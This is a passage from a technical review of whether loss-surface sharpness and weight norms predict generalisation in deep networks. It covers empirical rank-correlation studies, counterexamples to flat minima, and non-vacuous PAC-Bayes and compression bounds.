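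They prove two bounds that contain Rényi sharpness. In one of them, the posterior is uniform over the ellipsoid $\epsilon^\top H\epsilon\le r^2$ and the prior is uniform over a ball of radius $R$ that contains it. The divergence is the logarithm of the ratio of their volumes,

$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)=\frac12\sum_{i=1}^{k_l}\ln\frac{R^2\lambda_i}{r^2},$$

which has one non-negative term per weight. The informal statement of the theorem replaces this sum with half the Rényi sharpness plus a constant, so the constant has to cover everything else, including the dependence on $k_l$.

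The Rényi term has almost no effect on the bound. For a layer with a million weights, half the Rényi sharpness lies between $-6.9$ and 0 nats, and the theorem divides it by about 100,000 for a training set of 50,000 examples. Going from the least even spectrum to the most even one lowers the bound by less than 0.01. The other bound divides the entropy by the number of weights inside an exponential, so the effect is even smaller, and neither bound explains why Rényi sharpness might predict test error.

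## Whether sharpness and weight norm predict generalisation

A bound that is far too large could still rank networks correctly. If it gave 44 for a network with 3% test error and 46 for one with 5%, it would guarantee nothing, but the network with the lower value would still be the better one. Theorem 2 ranks networks incorrectly across architectures, because it gives wider networks higher values although their test error is lower. Among networks of the same size, $k$ is constant, so only sharpness and norm can change the order. Several groups have therefore tested whether these two quantities predict generalisation, regardless of the bound's constants.

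SAM's results show that penalising sharpness during training can lower test error. They do not show that flatter networks have lower test error across different training methods. Even if they do, something else could cause both the flatness and the low error. The PAC-Bayes explanation of SAM depends on the strongest claim, that flatness is a cause of good generalisation. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses weight decay to distinguish a useful penalty from a reliable predictor. Penalising the squared norm of the weights often improves test performance, yet rescaling the weights can change the norm without changing any prediction.

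### True labels and random labels

As an easy first test, Neyshabur and colleagues trained VGG networks, a standard convolutional design, on parts of CIFAR-10 with either true or random labels. All the networks fit their training data perfectly, but only those trained on true labels can generalise, so a measure that predicts generalisation should distinguish the two groups. Worst-case sharpness did so for larger networks, but among smaller ones, those trained on random labels were flatter than those trained on true labels.

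To consider sharpness and norm together, they then varied the noise level for each network and plotted the expected sharpness against the KL divergence, which here is a weighted norm. The curves for true labels were clearly lower. At an expected sharpness of 0.05, for example, the networks with random labels had larger norms. Their curves also rose faster as the training set grew, as one would expect if each additional random label has to be memorised separately.

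The combined measure also predicted generalisation better than sharpness alone for the networks trained with 10,000 correctly labelled images and a growing set of randomly labelled ones. At a fixed expected sharpness, the networks with higher test error had larger norms. But the combined measure did not explain the effect of width. On MNIST, it fell as the hidden layer grew to 128 units but not beyond, although larger networks still generalised better.

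The weight norm is also flawed in such comparisons, because it keeps growing for as long as training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. The network can still lower its cross-entropy by making its outputs larger, which increases the weights. Neyshabur and colleagues point out that the final norm then mostly reflects when training stopped, so they divide norms by the margin, the amount by which the correct class's score exceeds the next highest.

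### Ranking ten thousand networks

Random labels produce extreme differences that ordinary training does not. In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) instead trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and the optimiser, and stopped each run at the same training loss. They compared over 40 measures with the generalisation gap.

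Their basic score is Kendall's rank correlation. For $N$ networks with measure $\mu_i$ and gap $g_i$, it is

$$\tau=\frac1{N(N-1)}\sum_{i\ne j}\operatorname{sign}(\mu_i-\mu_j)\,\operatorname{sign}(g_i-g_j).$$

It is 1 if the measure puts all networks in the right order, $-1$ if it reverses the order, and 0 on average if the measure is unrelated to the gap.

A measure can score well just by reflecting a hyperparameter that affects the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues consider one that reflects a network's depth and is otherwise random, which would reach $\tau=0.362$ in their experiments. They therefore also computed $\tau$ within small groups of networks that differed in only one hyperparameter, averaged it over the groups, and then averaged over the seven hyperparameters. The depth measure gets only 0.11 on this stricter score.

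Measures based on sharpness did best overall, while many based on norms correlated negatively with generalisation. Two measures combined sharpness with the norm, as the PAC-Bayes bound does. On the stricter test, Cheng and colleagues report scores of 0.360 for the one with expected sharpness and 0.398 for the one with worst-case sharpness. Ignoring ties, they put about 68% and 70% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Removing the norm barely changed the scores, which counts against the idea that sharpness must be combined with a norm.

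An average can also hide complete failures. Suppose a measure orders networks correctly in nine experimental settings and wrongly in the tenth. Its average error is 10%, but anyone relying on it in the tenth setting would always choose the worse network. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin et al., 2020) argues that a theory should hold across all the settings it is meant to cover, and scores each measure by its worst setting.

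They trained thousands of networks on CIFAR-10 and SVHN with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs. No measure had a better worst-case score than a coin flip, and each one always wrongly predicted the effect of at least one change of settings. This standard is severe because one bad setting outweighs any number of good ones. The breakdown by hyperparameter is more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of more training data, and norm-based measures did best on changes in the learning rate. All the measures had trouble with width and depth, though some PAC-Bayes measures were right in a large share of those settings.

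### Larger models and fine-tuning

These studies used convolutional networks and small images. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization*, Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2023) studied transformers, the architecture behind most current language models and many image models. They measured adaptive sharpness, as in ASAM, so rescaling could not explain a failure to predict generalisation. They also made prediction easier by comparing only networks with the same architecture and training examples. They reasoned that even if sharpness did not rank all the networks correctly, the flattest ones might still generalise well.

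| Networks | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet | Augmentation, weight decay, dropout, fine-tuning rate | Correlation with test error near zero or negative |
| 72 versions of CLIP, 71 of them fine-tuned on ImageNet | Learning rate, training length, augmentation and others | No useful prediction on ImageNet; flatter networks did worse on altered images |
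| 50 versions of BERT fine-tuned on sentence pairs | Only the random seed | Correlation of at most 0.04 |

The vision transformers' test errors ranged from 21.8% to 37.2%, so a lack of variation in test error does not explain the weak correlation. Sharpness also did not distinguish between fine-tuned versions of BERT, a language model, even though their error rates ranged from 45% to 95% on one set of sentence pairs built to expose reliance on shortcuts.

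CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions. Networks fine-tuned from it with a higher learning rate were flatter but did worse on drawings and other unusual images, plausibly because they had lost more of what CLIP had learned from its much larger original data set. But a high learning rate often helps when a network trains from scratch. Sharpness reflects the learning rate in both cases, so its correlation with test error can change sign.

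Andriushchenko and colleagues also studied 200 ResNet-18 networks and 200 vision transformers on CIFAR-10, and kept only those with at most 1% training error. Among ResNets trained with the same augmentation, flatter networks clearly had lower test error. Across all the ResNets, the rank correlation between sharpness and test error was weak or negative (0.30 and $-0.36$), because augmentation changed test error in ways that sharpness did not reflect. The transformers showed no strong positive correlation, even among those trained with the same augmentation.

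Results for a simple model suggest that no single definition of sharpness can predict generalisation for all data. In a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, $\beta_i=u_iv_i$, Andriushchenko and colleagues show that, under some assumptions about the data and with a suitable scaling, average-case sharpness is proportional to $\sum_i|\beta_i|$ and worst-case sharpness to $\max_i|\beta_i|$. For the coefficients $(1,0,0,0)$, both expressions equal 1. For $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, they equal 2 and $\tfrac12$ respectively. The first solution therefore has lower average-case sharpness, while the second has lower worst-case sharpness. Which one generalises better depends on whether the true relationship involves one input or all four.

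### Changing the curvature directly

In the 2022 workshop paper *On the Maximum Hessian Eigenvalue and Generalization*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton changed the top Hessian eigenvalue $\lambda_{\max}$ in several ways and checked whether test accuracy changed with it. They trained a VGG-11 without batch normalisation on CIFAR-10 to 99% training accuracy, with batches of either 100 or 5,000 images.

Raising the learning rate lowered $\lambda_{\max}$ at both batch sizes. Test accuracy also rose with small batches, but with large batches it stopped improving beyond a certain learning rate, even though $\lambda_{\max}$ kept falling. In these runs $\lambda_{\max}$ depended mostly on the learning rate. In a direction with curvature $\lambda$, a gradient step of size $\eta$ multiplies the distance from the minimum by $1-\eta\lambda$, so the steps overshoot further each time if $\lambda>2/\eta$. Large-batch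 training therefore ended with $\lambda_{\max}$ close to $2/\eta$, which is 400 for a learning rate of 0.005 and 40 for 0.05.

Kaur and colleagues saw the same pattern with SAM. As they raised $\rho$ from 0 to 0.1, $\lambda_{\max}$ fell at both batch sizes, but test accuracy improved only with small batches and sometimes fell slightly with large ones. They also found that very high dropout lowered both $\lambda_{\max}$ and test accuracy, and that batch normalisation improved accuracy without consistently lowering $\lambda_{\max}$.

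These experiments are better evidence about causes than a correlation across trained networks, because the researchers changed the curvature themselves. They are strong evidence that lowering $\lambda_{\max}$ is not enough to improve generalisation. They do not show whether another measure, such as the trace, would do better. Each intervention also changed other properties of the network.

### Sharpness and norm without a fixed formula

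Jiang and colleagues had combined sharpness and norm in a fixed formula, and a poor formula could hide a real relationship. Cheng and colleagues therefore keep the two numbers separate. They compare two networks only if one is both flatter and less complex than the other, in which case it should also have the smaller generalisation gap. The contradiction rate is the share of these comparisons in which it has the larger gap:

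$$\text{contradiction rate}=\frac{\text{pairs where the flatter, less complex network has the larger gap}}{\text{pairs where one network is both flatter and less complex}}.$$

If one network is flatter and the other less complex, the pair does not count. A rate of 50% is what guessing would give.

They combined four measures of sharpness with four of complexity, which makes sixteen pairs of measures. For each architecture and optimiser they trained at least 48 networks with different learning rates, batch sizes, weight decay and momentum, and kept those with a training loss of at most 0.01. All their sharpness measures scale with the weights. The one based on random noise is

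$$\frac{\mathbb E_{\delta}\big[L_S(w+\sigma|w|\odot\delta)\big]-L_S(w)}{\sigma^2},$$

where $\delta$ is standard Gaussian noise and $|w|\odot\delta$ multiplies each component by the size of the corresponding weight. As $\sigma$ approaches zero, this becomes half the trace of a rescaled Hessian. At $\sigma=0.5$, it measures how much the loss rises when the noise on each weight is half as large as the weight.

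One complexity measure is the weight norm. Another is the function norm, which uses the network's class scores on a fixed set of images. For each image, one subtracts the average score over the classes from every score, then takes the square root of the sum of squares over all images and classes. Two networks that compute the same function have the same function norm, even if their weights differ.

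The table gives contradiction rates for noise-based sharpness. "Small scale" means the limit of vanishing noise and "large scale" means $\sigma=0.5$.

| Networks | Small scale, weight norm | Large scale, weight norm | Large scale, function norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| ResNet18 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 49.5% | 3.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG13 without batch normalisation, CIFAR-10 | 61.0% | 3.0% | 3.4% |
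| Four CIFAR-10 architectures pooled | 65.6% | 29.9% | 2.1% |
| WideResNet without batch normalisation, CIFAR-100 | 51.0% | 40.0% | 31.3% |

(All these networks were trained with SGD.)

For ResNet18 without batch normalisation, two sharpness measures are no better than guessing at the smaller scale but rarely wrong at the larger one. Cheng and colleagues found that the scale usually mattered much more than the choice between the trace and the largest eigenvalue. This fits the negative results for $\lambda_{\max}$, which describes the loss only very close to the weights.

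The larger scale, $\sigma=0.5$, gives noise about half as long as the weight vector, which is much larger than the noise in the SAM proof. For a network with norm 50, it is 500 times SAM's usual radius of 0.05. The worst-case measure at $\sigma=0.5$ is closer to practice, because it searches the same region as ASAM does at its CIFAR-10 radius, apart from ASAM's small constant. Paired with the weight norm, this measure lowered the contradiction rate for this ResNet18 from 33.0% to 6.0%.

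The function norm was a more stable measure of complexity than the weight norm. When Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, the weight norm did badly because its size isn't comparable across networks, while the function norm still had a contradiction rate of only 2.1%. Nothing worked well for WideResNet without normalisation, where the best of the sixteen pairs had a contradiction rate of 27.7%, hardly better than the 29.1% for the function norm alone.

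These low rates leave out the pairs on which sharpness and norm disagree, where the method makes no prediction, and there can be many such pairs. On their own, large-scale sharpness and the weight norm misorder 19.1% and 36.4% of all pairs of ResNet18 networks without normalisation. Together with the contradiction rate of 3.4%, these figures imply that the two measures agree on only about 48% of the pairs. Replacing the weight norm with the function norm raises agreement to about two thirds.

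The function norm may also have an advantage because Cheng and colleagues predict the gap in loss, presumably cross-entropy, rather than the gap in error rate. If a network misclassifies an image by a score difference of 5, its loss on that image is about 5 nats. Doubling all the network's outputs raises that loss to about 10 nats and doubles the function norm, but the network still makes the same mistakes. The function norm could therefore predict how confident a network is when it is wrong, as well as how often that happens.

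Finally, Cheng and colleagues varied only settings that affect the randomness and regularisation of training. Andriushchenko and colleagues had warned that learning rate, batch size, momentum and, in normalised networks, weight decay largely reflect the amount of noise in SGD. The good correlations they found no longer held once augmentation varied too. The high agreement Cheng and colleagues report may hold only under similar restrictions.

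### Measures that move when test error does not

Small changes in training often barely affect test error, and a good generalisation measure should then barely change either. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, argue that many measures fail this requirement and call them fragile. Their clearest example is the path norm, which multiplies the squared weights along each path from input to output, sums the products and takes the square root.

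They trained a ResNet-50 on growing parts of Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. With SGD at a learning rate of 0.01, the path norm started near $10^5$ and fell steadily as the training set grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it was around 0.1 and neither rose nor fell steadily. With Adam at 0.001, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude. The test errors were similar in all three cases.

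The measure closest to the theory of SAM is, apart from small terms, the complexity term for a prior and posterior of equal width, which Jiang and colleagues had also tested. It varied less with the optimiser than the path norm did, but its values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 were nearly identical, although networks make far more errors on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. It also hardly changed when Zhang and Louis corrupted the labels. In the experiments of Neyshabur and colleagues, by contrast, sharpness and norm together did separate true labels from random ones. One difference is that Neyshabur and colleagues compared whole curves over many noise levels, whereas this measure uses a single level.

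Zhang and Louis also construct pairs of training runs that produce the same function at every step but have different weights. They prove that training at a fixed learning rate is equivalent to training with an exponentially growing one and adjusted weight decay, provided that multiplying all the network's weights by a common factor does not change its output. After $t$ steps, the weights in the second run are $\alpha^{-t}$ times as large as in the first, for some $\alpha$ slightly below 1. With $\alpha=0.9995$, they are about 150 times as large after 10,000 steps. Any measure that depends on the raw size of the weights grows without any change in test error.

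They count standard PAC-Bayes measures among those affected, which is correct if the noise level $\sigma$ stays fixed. If one instead sets $\sigma$ to the largest noise the network tolerates, $\sigma$ grows by the same factor as the weights, so the ratio $\|w\|_2/\sigma$ does not change. The function norm and the weight-scaled sharpness of Cheng and colleagues are also unaffected.

But even those measures depend on the optimiser. When Cheng and colleagues trained ResNet18 with batch normalisation, small-scale sharpness and the function norm had a contradiction rate of 1.2% with SGD and 44.1% with AdamW, a variant of Adam. For sharpness at the larger scale, the rates were 1.5% and 3.6%. So the warning about fragility applies more to the curvature at the minimum than to sharpness measured further out.

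As an alternative, Zhang and Louis recommend a PAC-Bayes bound based on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training data. It ranks the three data sets correctly and follows the fall in error as the training set grows. But it depends only on the architecture and the data, so it has the same value for a network trained with SGD as for one trained with SAM and cannot explain the difference between them.

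### A predictor need not be a cause

Dziugaite and colleagues use the support vector machine, a linear classifier, to show that a quantity can appear in a valid bound without causing low test error. The method finds the shortest weight vector $w$ that gives every training example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. A quantity proportional to $\|w\|_2/n$ bounds its test error. Across data sets, a small norm goes with a wide gap between the classes, and so with low error.

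If we now multiply $w$ by ten, the bound becomes ten times larger, but the predictions and test error stay the same because only the sign of the score matters. The norm was informative only because of how the training method had produced it from the data. Flatness could be informative about deep networks in the same way, as a by-product of training that happens to accompany good solutions.

Flatness alone does not guarantee that a solution generalises. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) studied networks with one hidden layer, measuring sharpness by the trace of the Hessian. For a simple task, they proved that the flattest networks generalise if the hidden units have no bias (a constant added to a unit's input). With biases, the flattest solution can be wrong on every input outside the training set.

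A short calculation shows how this happens. Let the inputs be lists of $p$ numbers, each $+1$ or $-1$, and the correct answers also $+1$ or $-1$. The network is $f(x)=\sum_j a_j\max(0,u_j^\top x+b_j)$, and the loss is half the squared error. At a perfect fit, the trace of the Hessian is the average squared length of the gradient of $f$ over the training inputs. A unit that is active on an input, with value $z_j>0$, contributes

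$$z_j^2+a_j^2(p+1)\ \ge\ 2\sqrt{p+1}\,|a_j|z_j.$$

The terms $a_jz_j$ must add up to $+1$ or $-1$, so no perfect fit has a trace below $2\sqrt{p+1}$.

A network can memorise the training set by giving each training input $x_i$ its own unit, with weights $u=c\,x_i$ and bias $b=-c(p-1)$. Before the cut-off at zero, the unit's value is $c$ at $x_i$ and at most $-c$ at every other input, since those differ from $x_i$ in at least one position. The unit is therefore active only at $x_i$. With output weight $a=y_i/c$ and $c=(p+1)^{1/4}$, the network fits every training example and its trace is exactly $2\sqrt{p+1}$, the lowest possible. On every new input, all units are off, so the output is 0, which is never correct. Flatness on the training data therefore cannot distinguish this lookup table from a useful solution.

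Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) note in *Flat Minima and Generalization* that Wen, Li and Ma also found cases where some flat minima fail to generalise but SAM still generalises in experiments. In those cases, something other than flatness must determine which flat solution SAM reaches.

One might blame such failures on the complicated loss surface of neural networks. Schliserman and colleagues show that they also occur with convex losses, which have no separate valleys, and with minima where the loss is exactly zero throughout a ball. A version of their example has $2^n$ weights $w_i$ and one extra weight $w_0$. Each training example is a list of $2^n$ random coin flips $z_i$, each 0 or 1, and the loss is

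$$\frac12\max\!\left(\sqrt{w_0^2+\sum_i z_iw_i^2}-0.1,\ 0\right)^{2}.$$

With $n$ examples, each coin shows 0 every time with probability $2^{-n}$. There are $2^n$ coins, so the chance that at least one does this is about 63%. Setting that coin's weight to 1 and all others to 0 gives zero training loss, which stays at zero after any change of length up to 0.1. But on a new example the coin shows 1 half the time, and then the loss is 0.405, so the population loss of this flat solution is about 0.2. Setting $w_0=0.1$ and all other weights to 0 gives zero loss on every possible example, even though this solution is sharp, because any increase in $w_0$ raises the loss.

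Schliserman and colleagues construct convex losses on which gradient descent on the exact worst-case loss reaches a flat minimum with high population loss, while ordinary gradient descent generalises well. They also prove that SAM's excess population loss can be of order $\eta^2\rho^2T$ after $T$ updates. With a learning rate of $\eta=0.1$, $\rho=0.05$ and 10,000 updates, this equals 0.25, up to an unspecified constant factor. SAM can also end at a sharp minimum on some convex losses.

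These are worst cases, and Schliserman and colleagues do not suggest that SAM usually does worse than SGD. Their construction also has flat solutions that generalise well. The construction needs a number of weights exponential in the number of training examples, far more than any real network has.

The number of parameters, $k$, matters for the SAM bound. The bad solution has norm 1 and zero loss within a radius of 0.1, however large $n$ is. If we removed only $k$ from Theorem 2, the complexity term would shrink to zero as $n$ grew, and the bound would be false for this loss. With $k=2^n$, the bound is true but vacuous. A bound based on worst-case sharpness and norm therefore cannot drop $k$ altogether without using some further property of the network or the data, although the example does not rule out a much weaker dependence, such as one on $\ln k$.

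## How PAC-Bayes bounds for deep networks were made non-vacuous

The SAM bound is vacuous because of the prior and posterior chosen in its proof. With other choices, the same PAC-Bayes theorem gives non-vacuous bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. Researchers have obtained such bounds by optimising the posterior, learning the prior from part of the data, or compressing the network. If these bounds are small because trained networks lie at flat minima, they support the reasoning behind SAM, even though SAM's own bound does not.

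### Optimising the posterior

The first informative bounds for such networks appeared in Dziugaite and Roy's *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*. They turned MNIST into a two-class problem, digits 0 to 4 against digits 5 to 9, with 55,000 training images. They used SGD to train fully connected networks with one to three hidden layers and between 326,000 and 2.4 million weights. The networks' test errors were between 1.3% and 1.8%.

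They centred the prior at $w_0$, the random weights from which training had started, and gave it one variance $\lambda$ for all weights. This is allowed because $w_0$ does not depend on the data. The posterior was a Gaussian with a separate variance $s_i$ for each weight, centred at first on the trained weights $w$. They then ran gradient descent on the bound itself,

$$\mathbb E_{\nu}[\tilde L_S(w+\nu)]+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)+\text{small terms}}{2(n-1)}},$$

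adjusting $w$, all the $s_i$ and $\lambda$ together. Here $\tilde L_S$ is the logistic loss, a smooth upper bound on the error rate, and each step drew fresh noise $\nu$. After 200,000 steps they rounded $\lambda$ to a value on a grid fixed in advance, estimated the noisy network's training error from 150,000 draws, and computed the final bound with the sharper PAC-Bayes inequality, which compares two biased coins.

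| Hidden layers | Weights | KL divergence (nats) | Training error with noise | Test error with noise | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 2.8% | 3.4% | 16.1% |
| Two of 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 2.8% | 3.3% | 18.6% |
| Three of 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 2.7% | 3.2% | 20.1% |
| Two of 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 2.9% | 3.5% | 22.3% |
| One of 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 11.2% | 50.3% | vacuous |

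The divergence in the first row is about 0.011 nats per weight, compared with 5.3 in the SAM bound for WideResNet-28-10. It rises by only two thirds when the number of weights increases fivefold. The sharper inequality also lowers the bound, from about 24.5% with the square-root form to 16.1%. With random labels the divergence is 39 times larger, so the method does not certify a network that has only memorised its training set.

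Much of the improvement comes from centring the prior at the initial weights $w_0$ instead of at zero. The initial weights had a standard deviation of about 0.035, so their squared norm in the smallest network of the table was about 580. The optimisation started from a prior variance of $\lambda=e^{-6}\approx0.0025$. At that variance, a prior centred at zero would add about 118,000 nats to the divergence for the random starting values alone, enough to make the bound vacuous. These values contain no information about the data, and they add nothing to the divergence when the prior is centred at $w_0$.

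Dziugaite and Roy justify centring the prior at the random initialisation by symmetry. Reordering the hidden units leaves the network's function unchanged, and a prior centred at zero gives all orderings the same probability, whereas one centred at the random initialisation favours one of them. But symmetry can't be the main reason for the improvement. For 600 hidden units, they show in effect that accounting for every ordering could reduce the KL term by at most $\ln(600!)\approx3{,}240$ nats.

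Flatness matters as well. If the whole divergence of 5,144 nats were spread evenly over the weights and came only from noise narrower than the prior, the standard deviation of the noise would be only about 10% below that of the prior. So the noise on a typical weight must be almost as wide as the prior, yet the network misclassifies only 2.8% of its training images. In their talk *Deep Neural Networks* (2017), Roy and Džiugaitė credit the size, flatness and location of the minima together.

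However, the flat region is partly a product of the optimisation, which moved the weights as well as widening the noise. Dziugaite and Roy report that bounds this small required moving the weights, although the original SGD weights stayed closer to the centre of the posterior than a typical draw from it. The optimisation also reduced accuracy, raising test error from 1.8% to 3.4% for the smallest network in the table.

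Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2020), in *Tighter Risk Certificates for Neural Networks*, found the same trade-off between test accuracy and the tightness of the bound. They trained a four-layer convolutional network on all ten MNIST classes, with a prior centred at the random initial weights. Minimising a PAC-Bayes bound gave an error bound of 21.7% and a test error of 5.1%. A training objective that put less weight on the divergence lowered the test error to 1.5% but raised the bound to 36.5%. Ordinary training gave a test error of 0.9%.

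This approach gives uninformative bounds on harder data. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) lists an error bound of 90.0%, the same as the error rate of a constant guess, for the method of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues on CIFAR-10 with a data-independent prior.

### Learning the prior from part of the data

A prior centred closer to the trained weights would lower the divergence further. One can get such a prior by splitting the training set, as in the bound of Kim and colleagues. The first part, $S_1$, determines the prior. The posterior may use all the data, and the second part, $S_2$, with $n_2$ examples, supplies the training error in the bound. *Conditionally Gaussian PAC-Bayes* (2021) writes the result as

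$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\mathbb E_Q[L_{S_2}]\,\big\|\,\mathbb E_Q[L_{\mathcal D}]\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{S_1})+\ln(2\sqrt{n_2}/\delta)}{n_2}.$$

The split gives the divergence more weight in the bound, because it is now divided by $n_2$ instead of $n$. For a prior and posterior of equal width $\sigma$, the divergence is $\|w_S-w_{S_1}\|_2^2/(2\sigma^2)$, where $w_S$ are the weights trained on all the data and $w_{S_1}$ those trained on the first part. If half the data are used for the prior, the weight doubles, so the split tightens the bound only if the squared distance falls by more than half.

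Dziugaite, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *On the Role of Data in PAC-Bayes Bounds*, made the distance small by coupling the two training runs. Both runs started from the same random weights and first processed the examples in $S_1$, in the same order and batches. One run then continued with the rest of the data, while the other started its second pass through $S_1$. The final weights of the two runs were strongly correlated, which suggests that most of the variation between SGD runs arises early in training.

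This prior, combined with a posterior centred on ordinary SGD weights, gave a bound of about 11% for a small convolutional network on MNIST. The bound got worse the longer SGD trained, because lowering the training error required further weight changes that the prior could not predict.

They also minimised the bound directly, as Dziugaite and Roy had done. For a fully connected MNIST network with 838,000 weights, a prior centred at the random initial weights gave a bound of 30.3% and a test error of 11.6%. Training the prior on 70% of the data reduced the bound to 3.1% and the test error to 2.2%. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights reached a bound of about 23% and a test error of about 20%.

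(In 2019, Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvári had reported a bound of 2.3% for the same MNIST architecture with a randomly centred prior. Dziugaite and colleagues could not reproduce it, even after corresponding with them. In the later paper by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, whose authors include Rivasplata and Szepesvári, the best value for this architecture with such a prior is 31.6%.)

The shape of the minimum contributed little to these bounds. When Dziugaite and colleagues optimised a separate noise level for each weight, the levels stayed nearly equal. They also calculated the bound for a prior with the best possible width for every weight, which a valid prior can't have because those widths depend on the data. These widths tightened the bound a lot when the prior had a random centre, but hardly at all with the best learned priors. In theory, unequal noise can tighten the bound a lot,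 but here a good centre for the prior made it mostly unnecessary.

### Is a learned prior more than a held-out test?

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues achieved some of the smallest bounds with learned priors. For a 15-layer network with about 13 million weights on CIFAR-10, they trained the prior on 35,000 images and evaluated the bound on the other 15,000. The bound was 16.7%, and the noisy network's test error was 14.8%. But the second stage of training had barely changed the network, since the one at the centre of the prior already had a test error of 14.9% and the divergence between the posterior and the prior was only 0.0003 nats per example.

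As with the bound of Kim and colleagues, Hoeffding's inequality gives a similar guarantee without PAC-Bayes. With 95% confidence, the true error of the network at the centre of the prior is at most 1.0 percentage point above its error on the 15,000 images. If its error on those images is close to its test error, the upper bound is about 16%.

When the second stage did improve the network, the bound became worse. With a nine-layer network and a prior trained on half the data, one objective lowered the test error from the prior's 25.2% to 23.1% but gave a bound of 37.3%. Another objective gave a bound of 29.0%, but its test error was 25.4%, about the same as the prior's.

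Lotfi and colleagues conclude that bounds with learned priors explain no more about generalisation than the prior alone. A PAC-Bayes bound limits only how much generalisation can worsen from the prior to the posterior, so if the prior already generalises well, the bound does not explain why. They found that applying Hoeffding's inequality to such a prior gave bounds at least as tight as earlier PAC-Bayes bounds.

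Dziugaite and colleagues reply that the two guarantees apply to different networks, because a held-out test requires keeping some data out of training, while a PAC-Bayes posterior can use every example. They also argue that a held-out test shows only that a network generalises, whereas a small divergence shows that the training algorithm is stable, meaning that the remaining data change its result only slightly.

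This reply is convincing for the experiments with ordinary SGD weights, where the small distance between two training runs is a finding about SGD, but less convincing when the method keeps the posterior close to the prior by design. In both cases the bound does not explain why the network trained on the first part of the data generalises, which is most of what flatness was supposed to explain.

Using these bounds to choose between networks has the same problem. In more than 600 training runs on a tenth of MNIST, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues found that networks with lower bounds also had lower test error. If the posterior stays close to a learned prior, the bound is close to an error rate measured on held-out images, so we would expect this correlation whether or not flatness matters.

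### Code length instead of the number of weights

Compression gives informative bounds without a learned prior. Suppose that we can describe a trained network $h$ in $L(h)$ bits, using a code fixed before training. Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, use a prior that gives each network a probability proportional to $m(L(h))\,2^{-L(h)}$, where $m$ is any distribution over code lengths. For a posterior that puts all its weight on $h$, the divergence is the negative logarithm of the prior probability, so

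$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\le L(h)\ln2-\ln m(L(h)).$$

The last term is small, adding only 50 nats even if we allow all lengths up to $2^{72}$ bits with equal probability. The number of weights does not appear in this formula and affects the bound only if a larger network needs a longer description. The formula can also bound the error of a single network without noise, which is not possible with a Gaussian prior.

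The description of the network must be very short. For 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, the complexity term is below 1 only if its description fits into about 18 kilobytes, whereas WideResNet-28-10 takes 146 megabytes at 32 bits per weight. For the 1.2 million images of ImageNet, the limit is about 430 kilobytes.

Zhou and colleagues used standard compression methods that set most weights to zero and round the others to a short list of values. The code for the compressed network contains the positions of the non-zero weights, the list, and an index into the list for each of these weights. They could also add Gaussian noise to the non-zero weights. If the noise is wide enough to make neighbouring values on the list hard to tell apart, it matters less which of them the code specifies, and the divergence falls. Flatness enters their bound through this reduction, as a correction to the code length.

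Zhou and colleagues obtained the first non-vacuous bound on ImageNet, an error of at most 96.5% for MobileNet, a compact image classifier. Guessing among the 1,000 classes gives an error of 99.9%. In a comparison by Lotfi and colleagues, the same method's bound on CIFAR-10 is 100%.

Lotfi and colleagues shortened the code by training far fewer numbers in the first place. They write the weights as

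$$w=w_0+Av,$$

where $w_0$ is the random initialisation, $A$ is a fixed random matrix and $v$ is a vector with $d$ components, many fewer than the $k$ weights. Training changes only $v$, and it also learns a short list of values to which the components of $v$ are rounded. A receiver who knows the random seed can regenerate $w_0$ and $A$, so the code only has to describe $v$. With $r$ possible values, it takes at most

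$$\lceil dH\rceil+r\,(16+\lceil\log_2d\rceil)+2$$

bits, where $H$ is the entropy of the rounded values, the average number of bits needed per component.

For example, let $d=5{,}000$, $r=7$ and $H=2.5$. The code is 12,705 bits long, or about 1.6 kilobytes, and the divergence is about 8,800 nats. With 50,000 examples, the complexity term is 0.30, whether the network has one million weights or a hundred million. A larger $d$ lowers the training error but lengthens the code, so Lotfi and colleagues choose the value of $d$ that gives the lowest bound.

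| Data | Error of a constant guess | Zhou and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues | Lotfi and colleagues, learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | about 90% | 46% | 11.6% | 1.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 90% | 100% | 58.2% | 16.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99% | 100% | 94.6% | 44.4% |
| ImageNet | 99.9% | 96.5% | 93.5% | 40.9% |

The bounds without a learned prior are far above the networks' actual error rates, but they depend on the structure of the data. When Lotfi and colleagues shuffled the pixels of the images, networks became harder to compress and the bound rose. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that networks that overfit more need longer descriptions.

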